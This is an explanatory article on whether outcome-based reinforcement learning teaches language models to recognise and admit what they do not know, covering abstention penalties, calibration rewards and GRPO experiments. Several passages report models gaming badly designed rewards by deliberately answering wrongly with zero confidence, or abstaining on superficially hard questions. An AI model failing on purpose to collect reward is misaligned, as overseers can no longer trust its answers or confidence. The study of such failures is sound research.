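# Whether reinforcement learning from outcomes rewards models for knowing what they do not know

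## The claim and the terms it depends on

Reinforcement learning from outcomes trains a language model by scoring its final answers, regardless of how it reached them. The grader that assigns the scores is usually a program. Developers use the method to improve models at mathematics, programming and other work with checkable answers. As a side effect, it may also teach models to distinguish the questions they can answer from the ones they cannot. That would matter because language models often give fluent but false answers to questions beyond their knowledge, which researchers call hallucination.

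Suppose a user asks a model how many people lived in a small Norwegian parish in 1865. A census holds the figure, but the model saw it rarely or never in training. In its working, the model recalls roughly how large Norwegian parishes were, and perhaps the figure for a neighboring parish. It then answers with either a precise number that is almost certainly wrong or "I don't know". The open question is whether outcome training makes "I don't know" more likely in such a case, and whether it does so by making the model better at recognizing when it doesn't know the answer.

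### Training, abstention and calibration

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of mostly human text. Fine-tuning continues this training on a smaller set of example answers. In both stages, the model learns to imitate existing text.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts at a question. A grader gives each attempt a numerical score, called the reward, and the network is then updated to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, reinforces the attempts that score above their group's average. If a model tries a question eight times and gets it right twice, its success rate on that question is 25%, and GRPO makes the two right attempts more likely and the six wrong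 ones less likely.

A reasoning model writes out its working, or chain of thought, before it answers. An outcome reward is a training score that depends on the final answer and not on the reasoning. Training still updates the model on the whole attempt, including the working, so a habit of reasoning that tends to precede good answers can grow stronger even though nobody scored it. *REIN* (2026), which proposes a training method for more reliable reasoning models, argues, however, that training on outcomes alone gives the reasoning no supervision. It adds a separate reward for how well the model's assessment of its own draft answer matches whether the draft is correct.

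Outcome rewards differ in how they treat "I don't know". A correctness-only reward gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". An abstention reward scores "I don't know" above a wrong answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate abstention rewards can significantly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

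Abstention here means declining to give an answer, usually by saying "I don't know". The term is often used more broadly. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines it as refusal to answer a query and treats it as a spectrum that includes partial abstentions such as "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be...". The survey also includes refusals for safety reasons. A model that refuses to explain how to build a weapon may know how to build one, so such refusals don't show what a model knows about itself.

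Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being right. Of a hundred answers that a well-calibrated model gives with 70% confidence, about seventy are correct. Self-knowledge here means a model's ability to tell which questions it will answer correctly, and a model can be calibrated without it. For example, a model that gets 60% of questions right and states 60% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help in deciding which questions to decline. Wen and colleagues describe the usual method of abstention as estimating the model's confidence and declining to answer when it falls below some threshold. That method works only if confidence is lower on the questions the model gets wrong.

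### GradientDissenter's argument

GradientDissenter, a pseudonymous contributor to the forum LessWrong, made the case for the side effect in late 2025 in a short post titled *Ways training incentivizes and disincentivizes introspection in LLMs*. The post responds to experiments suggesting that language models can introspect, or observe their own internal states. These probably include the experiments in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), carried out at the AI company Anthropic, which Thomas (2025) linked to on the same forum on 30 October 2025. Lindsey recorded the pattern that a concept produces in a model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. He then added that pattern to the activations during an unrelated exchange and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. The two most capable models in the study,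 Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, detected and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time when he added the pattern at a well-chosen layer and strength.

GradientDissenter found this surprising, because imitation gives a model little reason to introspect. When the training text contains someone's report on their own mind, the model has to predict what that person wrote, and consulting its own state wouldn't help. So even a model that can introspect might learn never to do so when a prompt asks it to. Lindsey raises the same difficulty, describing the demonstrations of introspection in training data as "a playbook for *acting* like introspective agents".

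Reinforcement learning changes the incentive, because the reward falls on the model's own output. The argument then runs as follows.

1. In training, a reasoning model meets a question that is too hard for it.
2. In some attempts, the model introspects and registers that it does not know the answer.
3. This may be more efficient than memorising, for every question, whether the model knows the answer.
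4. The model states its ignorance in the chain of thought. Everything it writes afterwards builds on that statement, which helps it avoid a made-up answer and produce the best output it can under the circumstances.
5. The better output earns more reward, so the update reinforces the introspection that led to it.

The third step compares two ways a model could solve the same problem. It could memorise many knowledge states, each linking one particular question to "I know this" or "I don't know this". Or it could learn a single procedure that checks whether it has the answer to any question. The memorised store has to grow with the number of questions and doesn't help with a new one, while the procedure needs the same resources however many questions there are. This makes the efficiency claim plausible, but the post includes no measurements of the resources either method needs, and experiments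 would be needed to show which one a given training run produces.

The fifth step depends on a scoring rule that the post does not specify. In the parish example, a reward based only on correctness gives both "I don't know" and an invented number zero, so the honest attempt has no advantage and the update does not reinforce it.

GradientDissenter calls reinforcement the most likely source of introspection that shows in a model's output, but mentions others. Developers deliberately train models to answer questions about themselves, and a model might learn to introspect to get the answers right, although the training need not involve introspection. A very capable model trained for honesty might also learn to introspect on its own, though GradientDissenter doubts that training can separate honesty from the things that correlate with it. A footnote extends the reinforcement argument to fine-tuning,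 in cases where written reasoning improves the final answer enough to make up for the reasoning being less probable text.

### Doubts about the argument

The post gives token counting as an example of a model failing to report something about itself. The models GradientDissenter tried could not say how many tokens a sentence contained, except occasionally by chance, even though the count is a prominent property of the input and probably available inside the network. One commenter disputed that last point, arguing that training a model to keep within a token budget would put some pressure on it to count but little pressure to be exact, since an estimate to the nearest few hundred tokens would usually be enough. If the commenter is right, the failure is not evidence that imitation suppresses a hidden ability. The objection also suggests a limit on the main argument, since a model would learn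 about its own ignorance only as precisely as the reward requires.

The post also raises the concern that a narrow skill can be mistaken for a general one. A model might recognise when it does not know something because training rewarded that, and still have no general way to query its own knowledge. Two of the behaviours Lindsey tested in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were most sensitive to intervention at the same layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. A third, in which the model disowns words that the experimenter has inserted into its reply, was most sensitive at an earlier layer. Lindsey concludes that different forms of introspection probably rely on different mechanisms, so success at noticing injected concepts is weak evidence that the same model can notice a gap in its knowledge.

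Later work also complicates the post's guess about where introspection comes from. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested the public checkpoints from each training stage of the model OLMo-3.1-32B. The ability to tell trials with an injected concept from trials without one was absent after pre-training, and the study traces it to direct preference optimization, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. In OLMo's case this stage comes before reinforcement learning, so some introspective ability can arise without outcome rewards. This doesn't refute the argument about ignorance, because detecting an injected concept is a different task from judging whether one knows an answer. But it does make introspection in a finished model weak evidence that outcome training produced it.

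The same study supports another concern in the post, that introspection could go undetected in some models. When the researchers removed the mechanism trained models use to refuse requests, the models detected more of the injected concepts but also had more false alarms. Refusal training had apparently taught them to deny having internal states to report.

### Self-knowledge without introspection

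The post speaks of introspection, which is a stricter notion than self-knowledge. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, define introspection as acquiring knowledge that originates in internal states and is neither contained in training data nor derived from it. Lindsey sets four conditions on a model's report about itself:

- accuracy: the report is true;
- grounding: the report would change if the internal state were different;
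- internality: the influence of the state on the report does not pass through text the model has already written;
- metacognitive representation: the model registers the fact about its own state internally, before or while it puts it into words.

A reasoning model can fail the third condition and still be right that it does not know the answer. In the parish example, it might write down 900 people, then 2,300, then 1,400, and conclude from the disagreement that it does not know. Anyone reading the same working could draw the same conclusion. The memorised knowledge states described earlier do not meet Binder and colleagues' definition, because they come from training data. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, so it reinforces whichever route the model took to reach it.

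Accurate behaviour is therefore enough to show self-knowledge, but not introspection. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) takes this position after reviewing the evidence, including an experiment on linguistic judgements. Models in that experiment appeared to have an advantage in reporting on themselves, but this was largely an effect of similarity between models. Determining how a model arrives at "I don't know" requires evidence from inside the network.

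### Unanswerable and unknown questions

An unanswerable question has no determinate answer for anyone. "A train leaves Oslo at noon at 80 kilometres an hour; when does it arrive?" is unanswerable because the distance is missing. An unknown question has an answer, but a given model cannot reliably produce it. "What was the population of the parish in 1865?" is an unknown question for most models, though a model that has memorised the census can answer it easily.

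"I don't know" can be a good reply to both, but the two call for different abilities. A model has to read the train problem carefully to see that it lacks a distance, and the verdict is the same for every reader. Whether a model should answer the parish question depends on what that model knows, so one model should answer and another should abstain, even though both read the same words. Only unknown questions, therefore, strictly require self-knowledge.

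Wen and colleagues make the same separation in their formal framework. They write *x* for the query and *y* for the model's response, and base the decision to abstain on three functions with values between 0 and 1. The function *a*(*x*) measures how answerable the query is, *c*(*x*, *y*) the model's confidence in its response, and *h* whether the query and response accord with human values. The system abstains fully if any of the three is 0 and answers fully if all are 1. In other cases, the designer chooses how to combine them. Because answerability depends only on the query, replacing the model changes *y* and *c*(*x*, *y*) but not *a*(*x*). They add that answerability is hard to capture through confidence. For example, a model may be confident in the arrival time it gives for the train even if the question can't be answered.

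A model can identify some of the questions it can't answer by judging the question instead of its own knowledge. Models generally do badly on obscure facts, such as figures for small parishes, so a model that declined every question about a small parish would usually be right to do so. But it would be wrong to decline a question about a parish whose figures it had memorised. A convincing test of self-knowledge therefore needs questions that look equally hard but differ in whether the model being tested can answer them.

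Published work does not keep the terms distinct. *When to Speak, When to Abstain* (2024) calls a query unanswerable when neither the model's stored knowledge nor the text supplied with the query contains the information needed to answer it, which covers the parish question. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of whether models abstain when they should, uses a second language model to judge the replies. Under the heading of unanswerable questions, it instructs the judge to accept a reply that recognises the answer as either unknown or outside the model's own knowledge. On a test that mixes the two kinds of question, a model could improve its score by learning to spot missing premises without learning anything about its own knowledge.

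### What the argument needs

For outcome training to produce self-knowledge about unknown questions, four things have to hold:

- **A payoff.** Attempts that draw on self-knowledge must earn more reward than attempts that do not. A model might collect the payoff by abstaining, or by using what it knows about its own limits to reach a right answer in some other way, for instance by looking the answer up.
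- **An update that strengthens it.** The model has to produce "I don't know", or reasoning that leads to it, often enough in training for the algorithm to reinforce it. The update must also favour abstaining on the right questions, since a general increase in "I don't know" would only make the model more timid.
- **A signal to read.** Something in the network's activations must differ between questions the model can answer and questions it cannot. Researchers look for such a difference with a probe, a simple classifier that they fit to the activations to test what information they carry.
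- **A reason to generalise.** The model must learn a check that works on questions it has never met, in preference to a store of memorised knowledge states or a rule of thumb about obscure topics. Wen and colleagues found researchers divided over whether even direct training on examples of abstention produces a skill that carries over to new domains.

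## When a reward makes self-knowledge worth having

Self-knowledge raises a model's score only if the model scores higher by treating the questions it can answer differently from the ones it can't. Whether it does depends on the scoring rule and the actions available to the model.

### The value of self-knowledge

Suppose a model can choose between a few actions, such as answering and abstaining. Write *R*(*a*, *x*) for the expected reward of taking action *a* on question *x*. A model with no self-knowledge can't tell its known questions from its unknown ones, so the best it can do is pick one action and use it every time. A model with full self-knowledge can pick the best action for each question. The value of self-knowledge, *V*, is the difference between the two:

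*V* = E[max over *a* of *R*(*a*, *x*)] − max over *a* of E[*R*(*a*, *x*)]

E is the average over the training questions. Decision theorists use the same formula for the value of information. *V* is never negative, because a model can always act without using its self-knowledge. *V* is zero whenever a single action is best on every question.

### Guessing under a correctness-only reward

Under a correctness-only reward, answering a question with success probability *p* earns *p* on average and abstaining earns 0, so answering is never worse. If those are the only two actions, *V* is zero for any mix of questions, because a model that knows exactly which questions it will get wrong can't earn more on average than one that answers everything without knowing.

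In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this fact to explain why hallucination persists. The first half of their argument concerns pre-training. If a model failed to learn an arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday, it can't work that fact out from patterns. They prove that a pre-trained model's error rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

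Later training could remove these errors by teaching the model to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't because developers tune their models to do well on benchmarks, and most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for anything else. They imagine a model that always signals its uncertainty correctly and a similar model that guesses whenever it is unsure. The model that guesses gets the higher score. Of the ten influential benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, scores an unhelpful reply 3 or 4 out of 10 and a fair reply with factual errors 5 or 6, so guessing may raise the score there too.

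They also prove that abstaining is strictly worse than a model's best guess, whatever probabilities the model assigns to replies being marked right. The proof assumes that at least one reply is right and that the number of plausible replies is finite. Some reply must then have a probability above zero of being marked right, so its expected score is higher than the zero for abstaining. In the parish example, a model that assigns equal probability to every population from 1 to 10,000 scores 0.0001 on average by naming any of them. That advantage is tiny, but wrong guesses carry no penalty to offset it.

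The proof doesn't cover unanswerable questions, because no ordinary answer to them is right. If the grader gives every reply zero, guessing and abstaining score the same. But if a dataset lists "cannot be determined" as the correct answer to the question about the train from Oslo, that reply earns the full point. A correctness-only reward can therefore teach a model to spot missing premises without giving it a reason to admit that it doesn't know the population of a parish.

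Kalai and colleagues argue mainly about evaluations, which affect a model only through the choices its developers make. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) apply the same reasoning to the training reward, which acts on the model directly. They point out that a correctness-only reward scores a lucky guess the same as a well-founded answer.

### Penalties and Chow's rule

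The obvious remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers. Let a right answer earn 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ. Answering then earns on average

*p* − λ(1 − *p*) = (1 + λ)*p* − λ,

which is above zero when *p* > λ/(1 + λ). With a penalty of 1, the model should answer when it has a better than even chance of being right. With a penalty of 9, it needs a chance above 90%. With no penalty the threshold is zero, which is the correctness-only case.

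Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks choose a confidence threshold *t*, use the formula to set the penalty for a wrong answer at *t*/(1 − *t*), and state both numbers in the question. A threshold of 0.75 requires a penalty of 3, though the paper prints 2.

The rule is much older than language models. Chow (1957) looked for the best possible character-recognition system by assigning weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions, where a rejection means that the system declines to name the character. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, then described the optimum rule for rejecting. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) formulates it for a penalty of 1 for an error and *r* for a rejection. The system should reject when its most likely answer has a probability of 1 − *r* or less. This gives the same threshold as before. Compared with a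 right answer, an abstention loses 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1 + λ, so *r* is 1/(1 + λ) and the threshold, 1 − *r*, is λ/(1 + λ).

The threshold for abstaining depends only on the relative spacing of the scores for a right answer, "I don't know" and a wrong answer. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) relates Chow's threshold to the cost of abstaining minus the cost of being right, divided by the cost of an error minus the cost of being right. Scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 therefore give the same threshold, 0.5, as scores of 1, 0 and −1. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) use this by shrinking all three rewards by a common factor when the threshold is high, which keeps the penalty bounded without changing the best policy.

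A faulty grader changes the threshold, however. Kalai and colleagues note that language models used as graders sometimes mark wrong answers right. Suppose the penalty is 1 and the grader marks 20% of wrong answers right. The chance of earning the point rises from *p* to *p* + 0.2(1 − *p*), and the model does best by answering whenever *p* is above 0.375.

A penalty also rewards only coarse self-knowledge, because the best decision depends only on whether the model's probability of success is above the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a threshold of 0.8, where the decision is the same whether the probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96. Damani and colleagues criticize abstention rewards for this, arguing that they never teach fine-grained confidence. They add that a model that has learned to abstain on difficult questions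 may stop attempting them, and so never learn to solve them. Kalai and colleagues propose varying the threshold from prompt to prompt, which requires finer distinctions. If the probability of success is 0.6, the model should answer when the threshold is 0.5 and abstain when it is 0.75.

### A worked example

The table compares three settings for a set of questions, half of which the model has a 90% chance of answering correctly and half a 10% chance. The third setting rewards only correct answers and still allows the model to abstain, but also gives it a search tool. Searching leads to the right answer 80% of the time on either half and reduces the reward by 0.2 per use, so the average reward for a search is 0.6.

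| Setting | Best single action | Treating the halves differently | *V* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only reward | Answer everything: 0.5 | Abstain on the hard half: 0.45 | 0 |
| Penalty of 1 for wrong answers | Answer everything, or nothing: 0 | Abstain on the hard half: 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Correctness-only reward with search | Search every time: 0.6 | Search only on the hard half: 0.75 | 0.15 |

In the first setting, abstaining on the hard half gives up the 10% of those questions that the model would have guessed right. *V* is zero rather than negative because a model with self-knowledge can still answer everything. With a penalty of 1, each easy question earns 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average and each hard one loses 0.8. Answering everything therefore averages 0 per question, while answering only the easy half averages 0.4.

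Raising the penalty makes self-knowledge more valuable only up to a point. In this example, *V* rises from zero at a penalty of 1/9 to a peak of 0.4 at a penalty of 1, then falls back to zero at a penalty of 9. Below 1/9 the model should answer every question, and above 9 it should answer none, because even a 90% chance of being right is too low to justify answering. Self-knowledge has value only when the penalty puts the threshold between the success rates of different questions. If every question had the same success rate, self-knowledge would be worth nothing at any penalty.

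Even slight self-knowledge earns some reward, which helps the argument for outcome training. A model that sorts questions into the right half 75% of the time earns 0.2 under the penalty of 1, half of what perfect sorting earns. The search setting requires more accurate sorting because always searching is already a good policy. There, a model should act on its own judgement only if it sorts more than 62.5% of the questions correctly.

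The search setting shows that *V* can be positive even though "I don't know" earns nothing. The model should search whenever its chance of answering correctly unaided is below 0.6, so it needs to know which side of that threshold it is on, for the same reason as before. The 0.2 penalty for searching is an addition to a correctness-only reward. A designer can deduct it explicitly, or it can represent the right answers a model loses elsewhere by using up a limited budget. Self-knowledge would still have some value without the penalty. Always searching would earn 0.8 and selective searching 0.85, because the tool is less reliable than the model's own memory on the easy half. If the tool had no penalty and was right at least 90% of the time, self-knowledge would have no value, because searching would be at least as good as answering unaided on every question.

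### Rewards for stated confidence

A designer can also ask the model for an answer and the probability that it is right, and score both. Let *q* be the stated confidence, and let *y* be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The Brier score is (*q* − *y*)², and lower is better. On average it is lowest when *q* equals the true probability *p*. Statisticians call scoring rules with this property proper.

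The Brier score is a poor reward on its own, because a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence in it. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier score alone, its accuracy did fall to zero, with perfect calibration. Their own method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), therefore adds the score to a correctness reward:

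*R* = *y* − (*q* − *y*)²

If a model states confidence *q* in its answer, it receives a reward of 1 − (1 − *q*)² when the answer is right and −*q*² when it is wrong. Damani and colleagues prove that, for any given answer, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating the true probability that the answer is right. They also prove that, among answers with honestly stated confidence, the one most likely to be right has the highest expected reward.

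The proof is short for this particular reward. The expected reward is

*p* − *p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*².

Its derivative with respect to *q* is 2(*p* − *q*), so the maximum is at *q* = *p*. There the expression equals *p*², which rises with *p*, so a model never gains by choosing a worse answer.

By the same result, a model that states its true probability *p* of being right on each question earns, on average, the mean of *p*². A model that can't tell which questions it is more likely to get right does best by stating its average success rate every time, and earns the square of that average. The difference is the value of self-knowledge, and it equals the variance of *p* across questions. In the worked example it is 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16. Both models are perfectly calibrated, so RLCR rewards both calibration and the ability to tell which answers are right.

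Replacing the Brier score with another proper scoring rule can make a deliberate error more rewarding than an honest guess. For a stated confidence *q*, the logarithmic score gives ln *q* for a right answer and ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one. If a right answer also gets a correctness reward of 1, an honest 50% guess has an expected reward of 0.5 + ln 0.5, or about −0.19, while a deliberate error with zero confidence gets 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, calculate that the deliberate error has the higher expected reward whenever the model's chance of being right is below about 65%.

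Raising the reward for correctness doesn't solve the problem. Damani and colleagues show that, for a penalty *S*(*q*, *y*) and a correctness reward of size *w*, honest effort is always the best strategy only if *S*(*p*, 1) − *S*(*p*, 0) is at most *w* for every *p*. For the Brier score the difference is 1 − 2*p*, which never exceeds 1, so a correctness reward of 1 is just enough. For the logarithmic score it is ln((1 − *p*)/*p*), which grows without limit as *p* approaches zero, so however large the correctness reward, a deliberate error has a higher expected reward on some hard questions. The weights matter for bounded scores too. If the Brier term counts double, the expected reward for honest effort becomes 2*p*² − *p*, which is negative for any chance of being correct between zero and 50%.

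Training runs only partly support the theory. Damani and colleagues built an artificial task in which a model had to predict the next draw from five options after seeing at most five earlier draws. The model trained with the logarithmic reward gave an invalid answer with zero confidence on nearly every question, while the one trained with RLCR predicted 34.4% of draws correctly. But the logarithmic reward did not cause this failure on HotpotQA, a set of questions about accompanying paragraphs.

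Tan and colleagues found deliberate failure on ordinary datasets. They trained the small model Qwen 2.5 (3B) on a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed. With the Brier term doubled, its accuracy was 53% on easy questions and 10% on hard ones, compared with 63% and 21% under a correctness-only reward. Models trained on rewards of this kind sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The reward favours this reply even on questions the model has a real chance of getting right, so more frequent "I don't know" is weak evidence of self-knowledge unless the scoring rule is known to be sound.

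One fix is to bound the logarithm. Tan and colleagues gave the logarithmic term a weight of about 0.19. With that weight, the expected reward rises with the chance of being right once that chance exceeds 1/203. But when the chance is below about 1.3%, a deliberate error with zero confidence still earns more than trying to answer correctly. The team found no sign of deliberate failure in training, but suggests preventing it by limiting stated confidence to between 1/203 and 202/203.

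They also prove a connection between confidence rewards and Chow's rule. Stating a confidence of 70% amounts to agreeing to answer at every threshold below 0.7 and abstain at every threshold above it. A designer can therefore build a sound confidence reward by adding up abstention rewards over all thresholds, with any positive weighting that keeps the total finite. RLCR is one such reward. If a right answer earns 2(1 − *t*) and a wrong one loses 2*t* at each threshold *t*, adding these up from 0 to the stated confidence *q* gives exactly RLCR's reward, which is 1 − (1 − *q*)² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one. RLCR therefore tests a model's self-knowledge at every threshold, while an abstention reward with a fixed penalty tests it at only one.

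However, RLCR does not teach a model to say "I don't know". An abstention that counts as a wrong answer earns at most 0, while a guess with a 10% chance of being right, stated with 10% confidence, earns 0.01 on average. The trained model should therefore guess and state a low confidence, and someone else has to decide when that confidence is too low to act on.

### Actions that make ignorance useful

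With an abstention reward or a sound confidence reward, GradientDissenter's argument needs no further assumption about the model's actions, as long as success rates vary enough between questions. With a correctness-only reward, the argument needs the model to have an action that does better than answering directly on unknown questions and worse on known ones. Searching, thinking for longer or switching methods can meet this condition, but abstaining doesn't.

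Changing method comes closest to what the post describes, a model that notes in its chain of thought that it doesn't know the answer and then gives the best answer it can. Suppose that half the questions are known, that recalling an answer succeeds on 90% of known questions and 10% of unknown ones, and that working the answer out from related facts succeeds on 40% of both. Recalling every answer gives an average reward of 0.5, and working every answer out gives 0.4. Recalling the known answers and working out the rest gives 0.65. *V* is then 0.65 − 0.5 = 0.15, without a penalty, a tool or any credit for abstaining.

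This is plausible in mathematics, where a model that can't remember a formula can often derive it, but much less plausible for the parish. Estimating from neighbouring parishes might double the chance of getting the exact figure, but doubling a chance of one in a thousand adds almost nothing to the reward. A correctness-only reward therefore gives a model almost no incentive to find out whether it knows an obscure fact when it has no tool to look it up.

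A correctness-only reward can favor self-knowledge that leads to better answers, but it doesn't reward admitting ignorance. A model could learn to notice that its memory has failed, try another method, fail again and present its last guess as fact, since saying "I don't know" at that point would get no reward.

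## How training updates strengthen or remove "I don't know"

GRPO makes each answer more or less likely according to its advantage, which is its score minus the average score of its group. Whether an update strengthens or weakens "I don't know" therefore depends on how the other answers in its group scored.

### One update with eight answers

Suppose a model tries the parish question eight times. One attempt gives the right population, four give wrong ones, and three say "I don't know". Under a correctness-only reward the average score is 1/8, or 0.125. If a wrong answer costs 1 point, the average is (1 − 4)/8, or −0.375. Subtracting the average gives these advantages:

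| Reward | Right answer (1) | Wrong answer (4) | "I don't know" (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only | +0.875 | −0.125 | −0.125 |
| Penalty of 1 for wrong answers | +1.375 | −0.625 | +0.375 |

Under the correctness-only reward, an error and an abstention get the same advantage, but the update still favors answering because the five numerical answers have a total advantage of +0.375 and the three abstentions a total of −0.375. The update strengthens whatever the right and wrong answers have in common, such as committing to a number. With a penalty of 1 for errors, the totals are −1.125 and +1.125, and the update favors abstaining.

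Now suppose the group has no correct answers, only five wrong ones and three abstentions. Under the correctness-only reward, all eight score 0, so every advantage is 0 and the group gives no training signal. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, each abstention gets an advantage of +0.625 and each wrong answer gets −0.375.

Under a correctness-only reward, the advantage of "I don't know" is always minus the share of right answers in the group. Training therefore makes abstention less likely on questions the model sometimes gets right, and does not reinforce it even on questions the model always gets wrong.

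With a penalty of λ for each wrong answer, "I don't know" has an advantage of (λ*W* − *C*)/*n* in a group of *n* answers with *C* right and *W* wrong. This is positive when the share of right answers among the attempts, *C*/(*C* + *W*), is below λ/(1 + λ), which is Chow's threshold. The model needs no estimate of its own success rate for the update to push in the right direction, because the algorithm estimates that rate, roughly, by sampling. If a model is right 60% of the time and each group contains five attempts, nearly a third of groups will have more wrong answers than right ones. In those groups, a penalty of 1 will reinforce abstaining on a question the model should answer.

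A model that never abstains gives the update no "I don't know" to reinforce, so developers often invite abstention in the training prompt.

### Two-valued and three-valued rewards

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, compared two-valued and three-valued rewards in GRPO training. The two-valued reward is +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. This has the same effect as scores of 1 and 0, because subtracting the average removes the shift and their version of GRPO also removes the difference in scale. The three-valued reward is +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, so the penalty for a wrong answer is 1. They trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions. The table gives the CRAG results for the larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, without retrieved documents.

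| Llama 3.1 8B | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| Two-valued reward | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0% |
| Three-valued reward | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |

The two-valued reward eliminated abstention. The model had declined 15.4% of questions, and answering them all raised right answers by 2.7 points and wrong answers by 12.7 points. The three-valued reward cut wrong answers by almost two-thirds and right answers by 1.4 points. With retrieved documents, the two-valued reward led to 60.3% right and 39.5% wrong answers, and the three-valued reward led to 56.6% right and 19.4% wrong.

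The team also found that, under the three-valued reward, "I don't know" became more common during training in groups that otherwise held only wrong answers, and less common in groups with at least one right answer. Strictly, whether abstention is penalized depends on the balance between right and wrong answers in the group, although the team describes a right answer as penalizing it. In the worked example, "I don't know" has a positive advantage even though one attempt is right.

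A more direct method is to find out beforehand which questions a model can't answer. Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question. If none was right, they labeled the question as beyond the model's knowledge and rewarded "I don't know" with +1. This cut wrong answers on CRAG from 39.5% to 30.6% when added to the two-valued reward, but raised them slightly, from 19.4% to 21.9%, when added to the three-valued reward. The researchers attribute the increase to fixed labels going out of date as the model learns. GRPO avoids this because it samples new groups of answers during training.

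Changing the score for "I don't know" moves the confidence threshold for answering. With scores of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, abstention scores of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 correspond to thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The trained models abstained on 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of questions respectively, so the reward had the intended effect. Wei and colleagues prefer a score of 0 because it gave the best result on their measure of truthfulness, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. That measure already includes a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer.

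### Raising the penalty

A larger penalty should make a model more cautious. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) tested this in *Honesty over Accuracy* by training models with different values of the penalty λ, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They first trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B on 80,000 knights-and-knaves puzzles, with a separate run for each of six penalties. In these puzzles, every character either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver has to work out who does which.

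With no penalty, the model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With penalties of 1, 2 and 5, it abstained on about 5–10% of easy puzzles and 60–95% of hard ones. Mohamadi and colleagues report that fewer than 2% of answers were wrong at each of these penalties, but their separate figures for the penalty of 1 (77.5% right and 19.5% abstentions) leave 3% wrong.

The gap between easy and hard puzzles shows that the abstentions were selective, but it is limited evidence of self-knowledge. A puzzle counted as hard if its statements had a complicated logical form, which was visible in the question. Replies were also limited to 4,096 tokens. At the start of training, about 90% of replies to hard puzzles reached that limit, and each of those received half the penalty of a wrong answer. The model could therefore have learned to abstain whenever a puzzle looked likely to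 need long working.

At a penalty of 10, abstention on easy puzzles rose to 97% around step 80 of training, then fell to about 10% by step 300. On hard puzzles it stayed above 95%. The token limit helps to explain the spike. At first, about a quarter of replies to easy puzzles exceeded the limit and lost 5 points each. Even if all the other replies had been correct, attempts would have averaged −0.5, less than the 0 for "I don't know". Once the model wrote shorter and more accurate solutions, answering easy puzzles again scored better than abstaining. At a penalty of 20, where answering scores better only if the model is right more than 95% of the time, the model ended up abstaining on everything.

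The team then trained a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. These are the results on 2,538 validation problems, with 16 attempts at each:

| Penalty λ | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 93.4% |
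| 5 | 0.83 | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 95.8% |

The smallest penalty produced most of the benefit, reducing wrong answers by 5.2 percentage points and right answers by 0.9. Raising the penalty from 1 to 5 reduced wrong answers by only one more percentage point and right answers by another 5.8. Even when scoring deducts 5 points for each wrong answer, the model trained with a penalty of 1 scores higher, averaging 0.564 per problem compared with 0.557 for the model trained with a penalty of 5. The higher penalty made the model abstain more, but the model became little better at identifying which of its answers would be wrong. Mohamadi and colleagues used scores on these same problems to choose which version of each model to report, so the figures probably overstate performance slightly.

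### How the size of the penalty gets lost

A single model that is given the penalty in its prompt would be more useful than a separate model for each penalty, but it would need finer self-knowledge. Mohamadi and colleagues trained such a model on MATH, drawing the penalty at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10. Its abstention rate rose with the stated penalty but varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separately trained models. A model trained at the average penalty of 3.6 did slightly better.

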